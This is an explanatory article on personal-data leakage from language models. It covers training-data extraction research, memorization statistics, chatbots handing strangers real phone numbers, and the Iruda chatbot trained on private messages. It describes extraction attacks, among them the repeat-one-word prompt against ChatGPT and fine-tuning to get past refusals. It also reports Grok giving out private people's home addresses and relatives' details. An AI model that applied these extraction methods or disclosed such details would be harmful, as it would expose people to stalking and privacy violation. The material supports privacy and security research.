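Here *f* is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the tokens before it. *P* is close to 1 when the model predicts nearly every token correctly. Low perplexity alone was a poor guide, because a passage that just repeats "I love you" also scores low. The researchers therefore compared perplexity with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the passage, since such a program shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing but hardly shrinks a phone number or a random code. If GPT-2 predicts a passage easily and the program can barely shrink it, the passage probably comes from the training data.

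The researchers used this filter and five others to pick 1,800 passages, which they searched for on Google. OpenAI staff then looked for them in the training data. Of the 1,800 passages, 604 were memorized, and 32 of those contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, which the person had posted as the contact for a software project. Another listed the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in just one training document.

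Some of the output was both personal and false. GPT-2 wrote a news article about a real murder and identified the killer as someone who had died in an unrelated nightclub shooting. The murder and the shooting victim both appeared in its training data, but no document connected them.

OpenAI cooperated with the study, and two of its employees co-authored it. But GPT-2 was already public, so OpenAI could not fix the copies that people had downloaded.

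In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to copied passages, compared with 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model that had not been trained as a chat assistant, so chat training seemed to have reduced the problem. But when the researchers told the chat model to repeat a single word endlessly, it eventually strayed from the task and produced mostly nonsense, along with some word-for-word training text. They spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages.

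"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports that 16.9% of 15,000 ChatGPT outputs checked, or about 2,500, contained real personal details. The number of people affected was much smaller, and the paper mentions dozens. Its definition of personal details also included web links and social media names. One output reproduced somebody's entire email signature. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on August 30, 2023, and allowed the customary 90 days for a fix before publishing. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried.

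*How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (Oman Observer, 2024), first published in the New York Times in December 2023, describes a third attack. Researchers at Indiana University fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a short list of real names and email addresses of New York Times employees. The model then supplied work and personal addresses for more than 30 other employees, in response to requests that ChatGPT would normally refuse. One of the researchers emailed a reporter at an address the model had supplied, and the reporter wrote the article. OpenAI replied that safe fine-tuning was very important to it, and that it trains its models to refuse requests for private information even when it is online.

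In the examples the newspaper saw, 80% of the work addresses were correct, but many of the personal ones were slightly or completely wrong. Colleagues' work addresses usually follow one pattern, and the researchers had just trained the model on examples of it, so many of the correct ones may have been guesses. Correct personal addresses would be better evidence of memorization, because people choose those for themselves.

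### Telling a leak from an invention

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the email addresses a language model writes are real, since a model can easily invent them. The researchers gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, 5,000 prompts that invited contact details. On average, the model wrote 1,632 different email-like strings, of which 27 matched addresses in the part of its training data that the researchers checked. Of 939 strings in the form of a phone number, 15 matched. An earlier study using the same model and prompts reported 245 addresses without separating real ones from invented ones.

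To check whether a model has copied text, researchers look for its output in the training data. This is easy when the data are public. OpenAI has never published the data behind ChatGPT, so Nasr and colleagues combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte substitute and indexed it for fast searching. They counted a copy only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. To choose that threshold, they measured how much recent news articles overlapped with older collections by accident. Apart from quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

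A dataset used as a substitute for a model's training data misses any text its compilers didn't collect. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 on the web, but only 70 of the 494 had matched the nine-terabyte substitute.

A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so the researchers searched for each personal detail separately. A match is fairly reliable evidence of memorization for an email address, since two people seldom have the same one. It is weaker evidence for a name, because a common name will occur somewhere in nine terabytes of text even if the model made it up. The 16.9% may include some such matches.

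### Counts from 2026

Makhlouf and colleagues got many more real addresses from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its training data, a public collection called the Pile, includes a large archive of emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from that archive. They prompted GPT-J 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were blank. Averaged over three runs, the output contained 374 different addresses from the list, about 7.5% of all the address-like strings GPT-J wrote. It also contained 76 of the phone numbers.

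Prompting with the opening words of real Enron emails extracted 413 addresses, hardly more than prompting with the blank header. An attacker could therefore extract nearly as many addresses knowing only what an email looks like. The real openings helped more with phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180.

The next table combines all 63 runs, which used seven models and produced 315,000 outputs. It groups the addresses by how often they occurred in the training data.

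| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses | Recovered at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2 to 3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4 to 5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6 to 13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14 to 49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

An address can easily occur 50 times in an email archive, because every reply that quotes a message also copies its signature. Addresses that occurred fewer than 14 times had less than a 0.5% chance of appearing in any of the 315,000 outputs.

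Many Enron addresses consist of a first name, a surname and the company's domain, so a model could produce a real one without having memorized it. Makhlouf and colleagues still count such an address as leaked because it belongs to a real person. The table suggests that most of the recovered addresses were memorized, since the models recovered the most frequent group at about 160 times the rate of addresses that occurred once. If the models had been combining common names with the Enron domain, the two rates should have been about the same.

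Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, tested whether a model would reveal a particular person's contact details to someone who already had the text that precedes those details. The test used 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. Maricato gave the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia the text just before the address or number and had it write 32 continuations. A detail counted as leaked only if at least one continuation contained it exactly and the model did not also produce it after an unrelated text. The second condition excludes addresses so common that the model writes them anywhere.

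The model reproduced 80 of the 300 email addresses. It also produced 16 of those after the unrelated text, leaving 64, or 21.3%. For phone numbers the figure was 19 of 200. Details in computer code and similar files leaked about three times as often as details in ordinary prose (35.8% against 12.1%).

### Guessing from the prompt

In a study published in January 2026, Luo and colleagues argued that most such successes come from cues in the prompt. They scored each case by how much of the address the prompt already contained:

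$$c = \frac{m_{\text{user}} + m_{\text{domain}}}{n_{\text{user}} + n_{\text{domain}}}$$

The two parts are the text before the @ sign and the domain after it, without an ending such as ".com". For each part, *n* is its length and *m* is the length of its longest unbroken piece that occurs in the prompt. Capitalization, spaces and punctuation don't count.

Suppose a village website says, "To book the hall, write to Marta Ellison, secretary of the Harrow Vale Choir, at", followed by marta.ellison@harrowvalechoir.example. (The person and the choir are invented.) Both parts of the address, 12 and 15 letters long, already appear in the sentence, so the score is 27/27, or 1. A model that was never trained on the page, or a human reader, might well complete the address correctly.

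Suppose the secretary uses kestrel47@postbox.example instead. The longest piece of "kestrel47" that appears in the sentence is two letters long, and the same is true of "postbox", so the score is 4/16, or 0.25. A model that completes this version correctly has almost certainly memorized the address.

Searching the training data would confirm both addresses. Maricato's unrelated text probably wouldn't show that the first was a guess either, because it wouldn't mention Ellison or the choir, so the model would have no reason to write the address. Only the overlap score distinguishes the two cases.

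Luo and colleagues ran this kind of test on a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, giving it the 100 tokens before each address. It completed 527 addresses correctly, about 1% of those tested. The average score was 0.90 for correct completions and 0.50 for incorrect ones, and almost no completions scoring below 0.5 were correct. When given only a person's name, the model produced the right address even less often. About four-fifths of the addresses it got right this way were Gmail addresses, most of them built from the name.

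A high score doesn't prove that the model guessed, because it could also have memorized an address that happens to contain its owner's name. A comparison with addresses the model had never trained on is more convincing. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 such addresses and found that, at similar scores, the model completed them about as often as those from its training data, so its success on the training addresses was no better than guessing.

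They also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, where it completed 333 addresses correctly, again about 1%. The average score was 0.77 for correct completions and 0.55 for wrong ones. This gap is narrower than in the multilingual model, so memorization could explain more of the correct completions. The comparison with unseen addresses covered only the multilingual models.

The results disagree partly because the researchers counted differently. Luo and colleagues took only the model's most likely continuation, while Maricato counted an address if it appeared in any of 32 continuations. The Pile also contains a lot of code and email, where the same address can recur many times. The 21.3% figure probably overstates memorization, since some of those addresses could be guessed from the preceding text. But guessing can't easily explain why GPT-J produced hundreds of real addresses when prompted with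 headers that contained no names, or why frequent addresses leaked much more often than rare ones.

### Mosaic memory and the removal of duplicates

Removing repeated text before training has protected people less than it should if repetition is what makes a detail leak. Maricato found no measurable drop in leaks from a version of Pythia trained on data without duplicate documents. Nasr and colleagues extracted about 1.3 million different 50-token passages from Pythia with or without such cleaning. One reason is that most developers remove only whole documents that are nearly identical, which leaves repetition within a document. GPT-2's training data had been cleaned this way, but a single page could still repeat the same web link dozens of times, and the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that Carlini and colleagues tested with 33 or more repetitions.

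Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found another reason, which is that near-duplicates also add to memorization. They wrote canary passages of 100 tokens, made altered copies, and continued training four small models on the results. They then used membership inference to measure how strongly each model had memorized the original passage, and expressed the effect of one altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy.

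With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, an altered copy counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact one, so two altered copies had more effect than one exact copy. With half of the tokens replaced, an altered copy counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed much of the wording counted for only 0.13 to 0.34, so shared words mattered much more than shared meaning. The researchers call this mosaic memory, because the model assembles a passage from overlapping fragments.

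Near-duplicates are common even in cleaned data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a training collection of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed about half of the original text as duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each. From a scan of 5% of the collection, they estimated that each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies that differed by no more than 14 small edits. Some developers go further and delete any run of 50 tokens that occurs twice. The researchers estimate that even then, about 2,500 near-copies per passage with up to 20 edits would remain.

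A plumber's contact details might appear in 60 business directories, each with slightly different wording around them. A filter that deletes long identical runs of text would miss these entries, so the model would process the same number 60 times. Deleting shorter runs would catch more of these cases but leave gaps in many ordinary documents. A developer could instead count how often each phone number or address occurs, whatever the text around it, and remove the frequent ones. Shilov and colleagues measured memorization of whole passages rather than of a number inside them, so it is uncertain how much the varied directory entries would increase memorization of the plumber's number.

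### Small open models and commercial ones

All the 2026 measurements of contact details described here come from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, mostly trained on data that anyone can search. The largest commercial models are much bigger, and size affects how many addresses can be recovered. In the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 6 real addresses per run from a version with 160 million parameters and 263 from one with 1.4 billion.

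That trend is not a reliable guide to current commercial systems. Their developers train them on far more text, which leaves less capacity to memorize any one page. Developers can also filter out personal details before training, and they train models to refuse requests for such details. But the ChatGPT attack showed that refusals and chat training can hide memorized text without removing it. When Nasr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the beginnings of passages they had already extracted from it, the model completed only 3.5% of them exactly. Used alone, this standard test would have suggested that the model had memorized very little.

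Some commercial models released since then still appear to hold long stretches of their training text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers bypassed the safeguards of deployed systems and extracted large parts of copyrighted books almost word for word. This may not apply to contact details, because popular books appear online in many copies and excerpts, unlike most people's phone numbers. The 2023 attacks still seem to provide the latest published counts of contact details extracted from a commercial model.

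Repeated details probably also leak more often from commercial models, though probably not at the same rates. If a model was trained on the pages where people's numbers appear, a person whose number is on dozens of them is at more risk than one whose number is on a single page. The early attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT returned the details of arbitrary people. To target a chosen person, as Maricato did, an attacker needs the text that came before the detail, and usually gets it from a page that already shows the detail. The exception is a page that its owner has since taken down. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had memorized some text that was no longer on the linked web pages, which made the model one of the few remaining sources of that text.

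## Chatbots that give strangers a real person's phone number

During 2025 and 2026, some people found out that a chatbot was giving out their phone number when strangers began to call them. Most of the callers were trying to reach a business and had never heard of the person who answered. These cases are weak evidence that a model memorized the number, because the chatbot may have looked it up or made up a number that happened to be theirs.

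### Customers for somebody else's business

Eileen Guo collected several cases in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, which MIT Technology Review published on May 13, 2026. A software engineer in Israel started getting customer service calls because Gemini, Google's chatbot, was giving out his number as a payment app's help line.

*'AI gave me your number'* (Cuthbertson, 2026) quotes an anonymous Reddit user who said that strangers had been calling for more than a month, looking for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith. According to the post, all the callers said they got the number from Google's AI. The account is unverified.

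The best-documented case is from Spain. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), a report in the newspaper El País, describes a 39-year-old engineer who received at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026. The first came from an angry customer of an online pharmacy who wanted a refund. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologized and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a fast version of Google's model, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact.

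Other people wrote or called about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. When the engineer could trace where they got the number, the source was nearly always Gemini Flash. The exception was a Russian man looking for work as a cook, who got it from ChatGPT as the contact for a restaurant.

A woman who messaged the engineer also lost some privacy. She thought she was writing to a clinic, so she asked about a gynecological laser treatment and described the symptoms she wanted to treat. Her name and photograph came with the message. She disclosed this health information to a stranger only because the number was wrong, and no model had stored any of it.

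### Where the Spanish number came from

Google told El País that the answers might be hallucinations, meaning that the model made them up. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026). This makes it less likely that Gemini copied the number from a live page, though search engines can miss numbers that are in scanned documents or have unusual spacing.

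The engineer has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. Elia (2026) reports in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* that Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots associate the number with businesses because some web pages did. A model could have kept a number from an old directory long after the page disappeared. But an old listing should connect the number with one company or one trade, and these callers wanted a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop, a car wash and a restaurant.

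José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated the number without drawing on any business record. The repetition seems at first to count against this. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and mostly begin with 6, which leaves about 100 million possibilities. If a model chose evenly among them, a million invented numbers would have only about a 1% chance of including the engineer's, and eight hits would be practically impossible.

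However, as Hernández-Orallo points out, models don't choose numbers evenly. As a made-up example, suppose a model favors certain runs of digits, so that one in 10,000 of the Spanish mobile numbers it invents is the engineer's. A million invented numbers would then include his about 100 times, and if one user in ten dialed it, he would get about ten calls. When very many people use the same chatbot, even a slight preference is enough to cause repeated calls to one person. There is also a selection effect, because reporters hear about the people whose numbers happen to recur.

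It is harder to explain why ChatGPT gave the same number as Gemini. Both models could have generated it independently if its digits follow an obvious pattern, but the reports don't describe the digits. Both could also have learned it from the same text, such as a website template or sample form that used it as a placeholder. A model might then produce it as a typical Spanish business number, which would also explain why it was given for a variety of businesses. Nobody has reported finding such a page. If one exists, the models memorized the number without connecting it to the engineer.

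Google could test these explanations by asking Gemini Flash for the contact details of many small Spanish businesses with web access switched off, and counting how often the number came up. If it stopped appearing, the model must have been fetching it from the web. If it kept appearing, Google could search the training data to check whether the number was there. An outsider can run the first test on a version of the model that allows web access to be turned off, but only Google can search the training data.

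A chatbot may attach a memorized number to the wrong company, so a wrong label is weak evidence of where the number came from. The Israeli engineer's number could therefore have been memorized, looked up or invented. Memorization or lookup would be much more likely if he had once published the number on a page that also discussed payments.

In the Reddit case, the number may well have come from a web lookup, because the user blamed Google's AI Overviews as well as Gemini. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, draw on web pages. A caller's screenshot of the summary's links could confirm this if one of the linked pages contained the number.

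Chatbots do pick up wrong numbers from the web. Virgin Media O2, a British phone company, reported in April 2026 that AI tools had given millions of people in Britain fake customer service numbers. Cuthbertson also cites the security firm Aurascape, which found that scammers plant such numbers in places like Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, next to phrases people use to search for an airline's reservation line. In *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026), Petrini mentions this kind of fraud alongside cases in which Meta's WhatsApp assistant gave a private person's number instead of a company's. If a chatbot can't distinguish a scammer's number from an airline's, it probably can't identify a private person's number either.

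### Asking for a person by name

Guo also reported that Gemini gave a researcher's phone number to a colleague. This is a different kind of error, if it is an error at all, because the number was right. Unlike many email addresses, a mobile number can't be guessed from its owner's name, so Gemini is very unlikely to have invented it and must have either memorized it or found it online. Asking several more times without web access would help show which. If the number still came up, Gemini had memorized it, though it could have memorized the number even if it didn't come up.

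Researchers at the University of Washington are studying such requests, according to a news item from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab (2026) that has the same title as Guo's article. A journalist ran the most systematic published test.

Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025) describes a test of whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, would dox people, meaning publish their private details without consent. The magazine Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, and it refused outright only once. Ten requests immediately produced the person's current home address, seven produced a former address, and four produced a work address. In about a dozen more, Grok gave somebody else's details, often a list of people with similar names and their supposed addresses.

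Futurism had asked only for addresses, but Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. In one case the relatives included several of the person's children.

Grok was probably looking these people up. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, Sherman (2026) points out that Futurism's screenshots credit at least some of the addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people, much of it from public records. A model is also unlikely to have memorized the current addresses of ten private people out of 33, because models seldom reproduce details that are rare in their training data.

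After Guo's article appeared, Novak, who writes for the technology news site Gizmodo, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. His results, reported in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), were almost the opposite of Futurism's.

| Chatbot | Private people's addresses (Harrison Dupré, 2025) | The reporter's own number (Novak, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Usually gave an address | Refused, and recognized that he was asking about himself |
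| ChatGPT | Refused | Gave a former number, and a former address when asked |
| Gemini | Refused | Refused, and suggested his public email addresses |
| Claude | Refused | Refused |
| Perplexity | Not tested | Refused, but gave his username on the messaging app Signal |

Novak's test covered only one person, a journalist, so it can't show that Grok had become safe or that ChatGPT had become worse. It does show that a chatbot that refuses in one test may not refuse in the next. When Novak asked ChatGPT for another number, in California, it gave him the number of a different man with the same name. A person with a common name can therefore get attention meant for someone else, and a stalker might go to the wrong person's home.

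This is also the clearest case of a chatbot looking up someone's details. The number and address appeared in a PDF of a request for government records that Novak had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016, and ChatGPT seems to have taken them from there. Novak had used that number for many years, so it may well have been on other pages too. Taking the document offline and asking ChatGPT again would show whether it had another source.

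### Public, but hard to find

Novak's number and the addresses that Grok supplied were already public, so whether it was wrong for the chatbots to give them out depends on whether it matters how hard a public fact is to find.

Sherman argues that making public records easier to search can put people in danger. To get a home address from a paper record, someone has to know roughly where the person lives, visit a government office, fill in any required forms and perhaps wait. Data brokers removed most of that work by digitizing the records, linking them to names and selling the result, often for a few dollars or less. A buyer anywhere in the country needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age. Sherman writes that abusive people have used such services for decades to find, stalk and sometimes kill their victims, most of them women.

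A chatbot removes some of the remaining work of finding a person's details. Harrison Dupré notes that the brokers' websites are crowded and confusing, but Grok seemed able to search them and check the results against social media profiles, school records and employers' websites. It combined in one answer details that a person would have had to gather from many pages. Under contextual integrity, this can break the norms under which people gave each detail, even if every detail was public. Novak, for example, gave the Federal Trade Commission his address so that it could reply to him.

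The counterargument is that this kind of exposure isn't new. Novak recalls that every American city once delivered a book to each household listing nearly everyone's name, number and address, and that people considered this normal. Sherman concedes that a violent person could find a data broker through a search engine, and blames the brokers for selling addresses. If anyone can find the information with one search, a chatbot's refusal may do little except inconvenience people with honest reasons for asking.

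The phone book is a weaker comparison than the search engine. It covered one area, so readers had to know where to look, and people could usually pay or ask to be left out. It also didn't list a person's former addresses, employer and children, and Grok's answers went well beyond a phone book listing. A search engine can reach the same pages as a chatbot, so the disagreement there is about how much the effort of searching still protects people.

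Researchers could measure how much a chatbot helps by giving two groups of volunteers the same names, one with a search engine and the other with a chatbot, and comparing how many correct addresses each group found in ten minutes. Futurism had no such comparison group, so its ten addresses show what Grok would disclose, but not how much it added to what a patient searcher could find. A chatbot probably adds little for a determined stalker who already knows about data brokers, but it may add more for someone acting in a moment of anger who might otherwise have given up after a few confusing pages.

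Documented cases of actual victims would be better evidence still, but Futurism's article describes none, though it invited readers to send in cases of AI-assisted stalking. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (OECD, 2025) classes the disclosures themselves as harm that has already happened, because they violated people's privacy. That is a reasonable way to count breaches of a right, but it doesn't show how many people were physically harmed.

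None of this helps explain what happened to the Spanish engineer. He was not easy to find before, and his callers weren't looking for him. Phone books also publish numbers, but that doesn't answer his complaint, because a phone book would not have listed his number as a pharmacy's.

### Refusals, removal requests and waiting

Companies mainly protect people by training chatbots to refuse, or by filtering requests and answers. xAI's documentation for Grok mentions filters that reject harmful requests, but according to Harrison Dupré, it doesn't list requests for personal information as one of the harmful types. xAI's terms of service do forbid users from violating a person's privacy. The company did not respond to Futurism's questions.

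A chatbot that refuses to give out an address can still help a user find one. In January 2026, Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. This was an easy test, since there was no name to look up. When Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to find an address, both described the kinds of places to look, and Gemini named particular people-search websites.

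Filtering requests about people would not protect the Spanish engineer, because his callers had asked Gemini for a pharmacy or a restaurant. A filter on answers would have to identify his number as private, but a phone number doesn't show who owns it. Google could instead let Gemini give a business's number only when it appears on that business's own website. This would stop both invented and memorized numbers, though users would more often get no number.

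Someone whose number is already circulating can ask for its removal. Google told The Independent that it has tools for such requests, reviews all of them, and acts when it has enough information to verify that the content appeared and broke its policies. That condition is hard to meet because the person affected usually never sees the answer, which appears on a stranger's screen and may be different the next time anyone asks. The Spanish engineer had a screenshot only because his first caller sent him one.

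The Reddit user reported sending Google a formal legal request to block the number from its models' answers. According to the user, Google had not replied and the calls continued every day. The user described more than a month of disruption but didn't say how much of it came after the request. In Spain, the calls went on for about three months. Petrini said the engineer could ask Google and OpenAI to remove the number under European data protection law, but it is unclear from the reports whether the engineer had done so.

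The effect of a successful removal request depends on where the chatbot got the number. If it fetches the number from a web page, the page's owner can delete it, and a search company can stop showing the page. Each data broker needs a separate request and may collect the same record again. California has rules meant to make these requests easier. If the model memorized the number, deleting the page doesn't help, so the company has to block the number in the chatbot's answers. Blocking is also the only remedy if the model made the number up, since there is no record to erase. To block numbers, the company must keep a list of them, which is itself a small collection of personal data.

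ClearNym, a firm that removes people's details from the internet for its customers, told The Independent that victims can't order an AI system to forget them and that there is no regulatory oversight. Europeans do, however, have a legal right to ask for erasure. ClearNym blamed data brokers for Gemini's mistakes and expected newer models, trained on more data, to make the problem worse. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because people who are worried about their privacy may buy its service. The forecast is doubtful for phone numbers a model has memorized, because more training data leaves it less capacity to memorize any one person's details. It is more convincing for numbers a chatbot looks up, because a chatbot that is better at searching will also be better at finding people.

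The engineer could change his number, but he would have to tell everyone who uses it, and whoever received the old number next would probably get the calls. He may have started getting them the same way, if he is right that a business had the number before 2021.

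## The Korean chatbot trained on private messages

Iruda, a South Korean chatbot also known as Lee Luda, replied with sentences that real people had typed to partners and friends. Users reported that some of these replies contained names and addresses. The source of Iruda's replies is known, whereas outsiders can't establish where the Spanish engineer's number came from.

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released the chatbot Iruda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Estimates of how many people talked to it within weeks range from 400,000 to 750,000. Iruda insulted gay and disabled people, which at first drew more attention than its use of private messages. Scatter Lab suspended the service on January 11, 2021, according to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture*.

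### Messages uploaded for advice

Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analyzed people's conversations. Someone who wondered whether a date liked them could export their chat from KakaoTalk, the messaging app most South Koreans use, and upload it. Science of Love then estimated the other person's feelings from details such as how quickly each person replied and who usually wrote first. An analysis cost about $4.50. By June 2020, people in South Korea had downloaded the app about 2.5 million times.

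Between February 2020 and January 2021, Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 app users, an average of almost 16,000 each, to develop and run its chatbot Iruda, according to *South Korea*, the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the official investigation. The messages were useful because Iruda was meant to sound like a close friend, and people write differently to a lover than on a public web page. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Intimacies* (Parke, 2025) places Iruda among the AI personas designed to simulate human intimacy.

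### A store of real sentences

Scatter Lab used the messages in two ways. It trained Iruda's model on all 9.4 billion, and it put about 100 million, written by women in their twenties, into a store of possible replies. For each reply, Iruda picked one sentence from the store. In general terms, a chatbot of this kind computes

$$\text{reply} = \arg\max_{r \in R} \; s(c, r)$$

Here *c* is the conversation so far, *R* is the store, and *s* is the model's score for how well the sentence *r* follows *c*. In training, the model learns which replies people tend to give to which messages. Its parameters therefore determine which sentence it copies from the store.

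Retrieving a stored reply differs from training-data extraction, in which a model reproduces text from its parameters, usually text that occurred many times in training. A store of replies keeps a sentence that one woman typed once as completely as one that thousands of people typed, and the chatbot can output her sentence word for word whenever it scores highest. Differential privacy during training wouldn't have prevented this, because it limits what the parameters reveal and doesn't change the stored replies.

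The way Iruda chose its replies also made some personal details more likely to appear. If a user asked Iruda where it lived, the best-scoring sentences would include those in which a woman had told somebody where she lived. The user didn't need to know anything about her or be trying to find her.

A store of messages is easier to search than a model's parameters. Scatter Lab could have looked up any sentence a user complained about, found whose conversation it came from, and deleted it. Developers of ordinary language models have no equally simple way to remove a memorized phone number. But Scatter Lab's ability to search the store was little help to the people whose messages were in it. They couldn't search it themselves, and most had no reason to suspect they were in it until strangers began posting Iruda's replies. It made no difference to a woman whose address appeared on a stranger's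 phone whether the chatbot had copied the address from a list or rebuilt it from parameters.

### What users reported

Choi, in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*, reported complaints that real names, bank account numbers and account holders' names were appearing in full. Bu, in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*, adds detailed addresses. An account number with its holder's name identifies a person, while an address identifies a household, though anyone who knows the people there can probably work out who wrote the sentence containing it.

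Scatter Lab replied that it had de-identified all the training data by deleting names, phone numbers, addresses, other numbers and English text. But Iruda gave out account numbers, so the company cannot have deleted every number. It also acknowledged that some details had remained, depending on the context. These probably included names, since many Korean given names are also ordinary words, and a program that deletes names has to tell the two apart. In a store this large, even a filter that missed only one sentence in 10,000 would leave about 10,000 sentences with personal details.

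Some users said that when they told Iruda a former partner's pet name, it began to write in a tone like that partner's. This was possible, because an unusual pet name might raise the scores of stored sentences from the couple's own chats. But many couples use the same pet names and write in a similar affectionate style, and a person thinking about an ex will notice any resemblance. A fair test would have compared these users' impressions with those of people whose conversations had never been uploaded. Scatter Lab could have settled individual cases by checking whether it had stored the former partner's sentences.

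No one has published a count of the people whose details appeared in replies. If each of the 750,000 users received 100 replies, Iruda would have sent 75 million sentences, fewer than the store contained. Many of those would have been common phrases, repeated often, so most of the private sentences probably never reached anyone. The complaints came from users who saw something recognizable, and only the two people who had exchanged an intimate sentence with no name in it would have noticed it.

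### The regulator's decision

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on January 12, 2021, and announced its decision on April 28, its first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the Commission found eight violations and imposed two penalties, of 55.5 million and 47.8 million won, for a total of 103.3 million won (then about $92,900).

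The main issue was consent. The two apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" as one purpose of collecting data, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The Commission held that nobody could have foreseen Iruda from those words. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021), a commentary by a lawyer at a Korean firm, reports that the Commission also reasoned that users could hardly have agreed to a service that might reveal their conversations to other people. Scatter Lab had therefore used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

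The Commission found that the company also processed information about people's sex lives without the separate consent that Korean law requires. The company kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and did not destroy or separately store the data of people who had not used the apps for over a year. Neither app checked users' ages, and Scatter Lab was accused of collecting data on more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

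The Commission contradicted Scatter Lab's public statements about identifiers. It found that the company had trained its algorithms without deleting or encrypting any of the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages. According to Park, it also considered it a violation to use messages in the reply store without pseudonymizing them. Pseudonymizing means removing or replacing details so that nobody can identify the person without additional information.

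Scatter Lab also leaked messages separately from the chatbot's replies. From October 2019 to January 2021, it published 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences alongside AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The sentences included 22 given names and 34 places, which Jo and Park both describe as districts or neighborhoods. They also included people's gender and whether the two correspondents were friends or lovers. These details would rarely identify anyone to a stranger, but a colleague or relative could recognize someone from them. The leak started more than a year before Iruda's release, and anyone who downloaded the file could have kept it.

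The Commission's chair said that the experts it consulted had disagreed and that the debate had been unusually intense. Park explains that companies find the rules hard to follow because, when they collect conversations, they may not know which product they will want to build in three years. Asking everybody again is difficult, so they write vague terms, which the Commission then rejects. Korean law also lets companies pseudonymize data to develop new services, but finding every personal detail in free text is very difficult in practice, and a company can't easily tell how thorough it has to be. Park suggests that the law should not punish a company for missing some details unless it did so intentionally or through gross negligence.

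That argument would help a company that had tried and failed, but by the Commission's account, Scatter Lab had removed nothing before training. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) see a wider conflict, because most countries' privacy laws restrict the use of personal data to the purpose it was collected for, while AI developers often want to train on data collected for something else.

The penalty came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. Reports of the decision mention corrective orders but no order to destroy the model. The Commission later ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model built on personal information it had received without users' consent, according to a Commission press release (PIPC, 2025).

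### The other person in the conversation

Every uploaded chat included at least one other person, who had not installed the app or seen its privacy policy and probably didn't know about the upload. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, argues that Scatter Lab needed the agreement of everyone in a conversation, not only the person who uploaded it.

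The 600,000 figure counts app users, so Scatter Lab probably held messages from many more people. If each user had uploaded one chat with a different non-user, the total would be 1.2 million. Some correspondents were users themselves, which lowers the total, and some users must have uploaded several chats, which raises it.

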